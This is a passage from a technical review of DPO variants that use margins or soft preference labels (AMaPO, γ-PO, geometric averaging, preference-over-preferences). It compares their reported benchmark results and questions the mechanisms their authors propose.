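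### Margins without a strength signal

Many DPO variants use a margin but no information about preference strength. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model, scores each response by β times its average log-probability per token, and subtracts the same margin from every gap between chosen and rejected scores. IPO, by Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which is (gap − 1/(2β))² in the notation of *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). Every pair has the same target gap, and training reduces any gap that exceeds it.

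*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) shows by rearranging the loss that plain DPO also contains a hidden margin. If the gap is measured only with the trained model's probabilities, the reference model's preference acts as the margin. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model makes the rejected response e²⁰ times as likely as the chosen one, so the hidden margin is −2. Once training has halved the log-probability gap, the rejected response is still e¹⁰ times as likely as the chosen one, but the push has already fallen to 0.27.

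Deng and colleagues want more training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Their method, AMaPO, starts from SimPO's gap and compares each pair with the average gap in its batch:

g = (average gap − Δ) / standard deviation · average gap

The margin is β · e^g when g is positive and zero otherwise. With β = 3, which worked best in their tests, and a batch whose gaps have an average and standard deviation of 1, a pair with a gap of 0 gets a margin of 8.2. A pair just below the average gets a margin of 3 and a push of about 0.88, while a pair just above it gets no margin and a push of 0.27. Qin and colleagues' batch margin for reward models jumps in the same way. The published formula also reverses when the average gap is negative, as it may be early in training, so pairs above the average get margins and pairs below it get none.

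Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, take the opposite approach. Their method, γ-PO, gives larger margins to pairs with wider gaps, because a narrow gap may mean that the label is unreliable. It chooses the margins by minimising the loss over them, with a penalty that keeps them close to one another and so stops them all from falling toward minus infinity. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where the gap is small, so those pairs end up with the lowest margins.

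The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the length of the answers.

| Method | Language model | SimPO | With adaptive margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMaPO (large margins for narrow gaps) | Llama 3 8B, base | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| AMaPO | Mistral 7B, base | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| AMaPO | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| AMaPO | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.1% | 34.5% |
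| γ-PO (large margins for wide gaps) | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| γ-PO | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| γ-PO | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| γ-PO | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.3% | 39.0% |

Two opposite rules both beat SimPO in every row, so the direction of the margin can't explain the gains. Several of the gains are also small. Sun, Wu and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4 points for each score, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence.

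Other results in the two papers also raise doubts about the proposed mechanisms. When Deng and colleagues gave correctly ranked pairs a margin too, the instruction-tuned Llama's win rate rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the base model's fell from 26.3% to 22.3%. Sun, Wu and colleagues tested robustness by reversing some labels at random. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, γ-PO's lead over SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% reversed and 1.6 with 20% reversed. The lead should have grown if γ-PO's benefit came mainly from ignoring bad labels. When they added γ-PO to DPO instead of SimPO, the largest gain was 14.1 points, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, but a constant amount of label smoothing produced 10.9 of those points.

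For the instruction-tuned models, both projects generated five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They could have used the difference between the two answers' reward scores as a real measure of preference strength, but neither did.

### Soft labels in the DPO loss

A soft label with target probability p works in DPO as it does in a reward model. DPO with soft labels is called conservative DPO, and Kim and colleagues' Margin Matching Preference Optimization also uses soft labels.

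*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* criticises it for what happens to near-ties. At p = 0.5, two answers are equally good and a developer may have no reason to change either, but conservative DPO still adjusts their probabilities until the implicit rewards match. The paper proposes to replace each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both, π(chosen)^p · π(rejected)^(1−p), and the reverse for the rejected response. The loss then simplifies to

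−log σ((2p − 1) · Δ)

The two losses push equally hard at the start and differ later. A negative number in the table means that training narrows the gap.

| Target p | Both methods, Δ = 0 | Conservative DPO, Δ = 3 | Geometric averaging, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.00 | 0.06 |

Geometric averaging has the same form as Tournesol's first loss for video ratings. Hoang and colleagues considered it a flaw that a middle rating had no effect, but the 2024 paper treats this property as an advantage. Both positions make sense, since Tournesol needs accurate scores and a language model developer needs good answers. Geometric averaging also has the other problem of Tournesol's loss, which is that weaker labels lead to wider gaps for the same majority.

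The paper reports consistent gains over conservative DPO, mainly when most labels are only moderately confident. Its soft labels came from the language model PaLM 2-L, used as a judge.

### Preferences over preferences

A strength signal doesn't have to be a grade. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, show a labeler two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and ask which is stronger. If the answer is A over B, the reward gap between A and B should be wider than the gap between C and D. The loss therefore uses the weaker preference's gap as the margin for the stronger one:

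loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

The two preferences can come from different prompts. Chittepu and colleagues treat the margin Δ_weak as a constant within each training step, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also limit the margins to between 0 and 10 and calculate them with a slowly updated copy of the model, because the margins in early versions grew so quickly that training became unstable. With β at 0.1, the upper limit corresponds to a difference of 100 in the log-ratios.

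This approach doesn't need a shared scale, but it requires more reading. A labeler may have to read two prompts and four responses to give each answer.

Chittepu and colleagues started with about 60,000 preferences from UltraFeedback and made 120,000 comparisons between them, using two sampling methods. In random sampling, they drew two preferences at random and trained on the stronger one. Each preference appears in four comparisons on average, so the model would train on the strongest about four times, on one of middle strength twice, and on the weakest not at all. In iterative sampling, they trained on every preference twice, each time with a weaker one as the margin.

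The main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and used the difference between two AI ratings to determine which preference was stronger. They used UltraRM, a reward model from Cui and colleagues, to compare the trained model's answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO.

| Training method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
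|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | n/a | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight (scaled loss) | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

These figures are averages over six runs, more than in most experiments on margins. Random sampling beat score-difference margins by 1.4 points on RewardBench, well outside the confidence intervals of about ±0.25, but its 1.1-point lead in win rate is within the intervals for that measure. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random sampling again had the highest RewardBench score (76.3, against 73.7 for score-difference margins) and the highest win rate (63% against 59%), but Chittepu and colleagues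 report only one set of results for that model.

UltraRM was itself trained on UltraFeedback ratings, so it is not a neutral judge. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. In one printed example, it gave its highest score to a list of ten street food vendors that describes La Condesa as a seafood cart, while other models' answers call it a Mexican restaurant. The AlpacaEval results, which come from a different judge, also support random sampling, but only narrowly.

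To imitate a realistic labeling project, Chittepu and colleagues then took 5,000 preferences and used GPT-4.1-mini to label which of two preferences was stronger. The other methods still used UltraFeedback's scores.

| Training method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.8% | 73.1 | n/a | 7.7% |
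| Constant margin of 1 | 61.5% | 73.5 | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| Score difference as margin | 61.3% | 73.8 | 56.9% | 10.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 64.0% | 73.5 | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 63.0% | 73.6 | 62.2% | 11.1% |

Preference comparisons beat score-difference margins by more than five points when UltraRM was the judge, but their AlpacaEval results overlap. No person judged the strength of a preference in either experiment. The main reason to use comparisons is the claim that people find comparing preferences easier than grading them, and this has not been tested on language model responses.

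### Extra training and noisy labels

Preference comparisons also give the model twice as many training examples as the other methods. To check whether this explains the results, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with the other methods for two passes over the full dataset. The win rate fell from 61.3% to 56.1% for score-difference margins but rose from 54.9% to 57.6% for the constant margin and from 53.7% to 59.5% for the scaled loss. None of them reached the 62.4% win rate of preference comparisons, and RewardBench scores fell for all of them.

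The check doesn't cover the small datasets, where extra training should matter more. According to the published settings, each update used 64 examples, so one pass over 5,000 pairs is only 78 updates. Preference comparisons allowed up to 156. A separate experiment with 7,500 preferences varied the number of comparisons:

| Comparisons per preference | Training examples | Wins against plain DPO, random sampling |
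|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 57% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 71% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 77% |
| 8 | 60,000 | 77% |
| 16 | 120,000 | 72% |

With the same 7,500 preferences, score-difference margins had a 60% win rate. With equal numbers of training examples, Chittepu and colleagues' method did three points worse than this. The 17-point lead they emphasise is their best case, which used four times as many training examples. Nobody trained the score-difference version for four passes on the small dataset, so the extra examples could account for most of that lead.

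In one test with noisy labels, they reversed some answers about which preference was stronger, with close comparisons reversed most often. A temperature τ set the amount of noise, and the chance of keeping the correct answer was σ(difference in strength / τ). If the strengths are differences between ratings from 1 to 10, a comparison between two preferences whose strengths differ by 4 points keeps the correct answer 98% of the time at τ = 1 but only 56% of the time, close to chance, at τ = 16, the highest temperature.

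Random sampling won 56% of comparisons against plain DPO at τ = 1 and 59% at τ = 16. Chittepu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to errors. It also suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on knowing which preference is stronger. A constant margin with two passes, which uses no strength information, won 57.6%. But the method won 62.4% with clean labels, and its win rate declined in another test that reversed answers regardless of difficulty. The strength labels probably help, but these results suggest they add a few points to the win rate rather than the full 12.

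### When accuracy and answer quality diverge

Accuracy on held-out preferences, which developers often use to choose between training methods, poorly predicted which model wrote better answers in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments. With 5,000 pairs, score-difference margins lowered accuracy by 1.5 points but won 56.9% of comparisons. The scaled loss raised accuracy by 1.2 points but won 50.7%, which is no better than chance. On the full dataset, iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost nine points, but its answers won less often than those from score-difference margins.

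Deng and colleagues' own results don't fully support their claim that ranking accuracy is the main determinant of success for DPO-style methods. Starting from the Mistral base model, α-DPO was slightly more accurate on RM-Bench (58.4%) than AMaPO (58.1%) and SimPO (56.5%). But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 17.2%, compared with 24.3% for AMaPO and 21.5% for SimPO.

Chittepu and colleagues suggest that iterative sampling overfits to weak preferences. It ranks more of them correctly at the cost of mistakes on strong ones, which matter more for the quality of answers. They support this with a bound on the error rate of a linear reward model. One term in the bound grows with

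√(1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + … + 1/mₙ²)

where m₁ to mₙ are the margins of the training pairs. A pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to the sum as 100 pairs with a margin of 1, so a dataset with many weak preferences has a looser bound. Random sampling leaves many of them out. The bound concerns ranking errors, though, so it can help to explain the RewardBench results but says little directly about generated answers.

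A simpler explanation is that accuracy depends only on which response has the higher implicit reward. If a pair is already in the right order, widening the gap between the rewards can't improve accuracy, but it does change the probabilities from which the model generates text. This fits the results for the constant margin, which left accuracy on the full dataset at 71.2% but won 54.9% of comparisons with plain DPO.

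*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* illustrates the conflict with a toy problem. The problem has 100 possible actions, and the true reward rises steadily from the first to the last. The training data cluster around actions 20 and 70. Conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but its most likely action stayed in the low-reward cluster. Plain DPO and geometric averaging exaggerated the rewards and moved probability to the high-reward cluster.

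The paper computes each final policy by multiplying the data distribution by e^reward, which is the best trade-off between reward and drift when β is 1. A smaller β would also have moved the policy toward better actions, so the accurate rewards aren't the main problem. Exaggerated rewards weaken the penalty on drift, as a smaller β does, and an offset may improve answers for the same reason.

### Falling probabilities and drift

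The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so a model can satisfy an offset in ways that the developer didn't intend. With β = 0.1 and an offset of 1, the three changes below all have the same loss:

| Change in log-probability of the chosen response | Change in log-probability of the rejected response | Difference | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
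| −20 | −30 | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become about 500 million times less likely. Its probability has moved to responses that nobody compared, which may be worse than both responses in the pair. A larger offset keeps the gradient large for longer, so more probability can move this way.

Deng and colleagues measured how likely the chosen responses were after training with different values of β, which in AMaPO also scales the margin. As β rose, chosen and rejected responses became more sharply separated, but the chosen responses clustered around a lower likelihood. Accuracy and win rate improved until β reached about 3 and then declined, which they attribute to the model degenerating. Their experiment changed the scale of the reward and the margin together, so it can't show how much of the decline the margin caused.

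Some DPO variants counter the problem by adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. IPO and soft labels limit it by pulling the gap back when it exceeds a finite target. Chittepu and colleagues cap the margin at 10, which is a weaker safeguard because the gap can still grow past the margin.

The effect of an offset on drift from the reference model depends on the offset's scale and form. When Amini and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 in the movie review task, rewards went up and the model drifted further. To reach a reward of about 0.8, a model trained with the logarithm of the score difference drifted by 0.4, while one trained with the raw difference drifted by about 1. The raw difference is never negative, so it increases the push on every pair, whereas the logarithm reduces it on close ones.

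Chittepu and colleagues used raw score differences as margins, without a scaling factor. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 30 to meet a margin of 3 rating points. They trained every version with the same β and plotted drift from the reference model during training, but did not compare win rates at equal drift. Some versions may therefore have won more often because they drifted further, and plain DPO with a smaller β might have achieved part of the gain. Training each version with a range of β values, as Amini and colleagues did for movie reviews, would separate the benefit of the offset from that of a looser penalty on drift.
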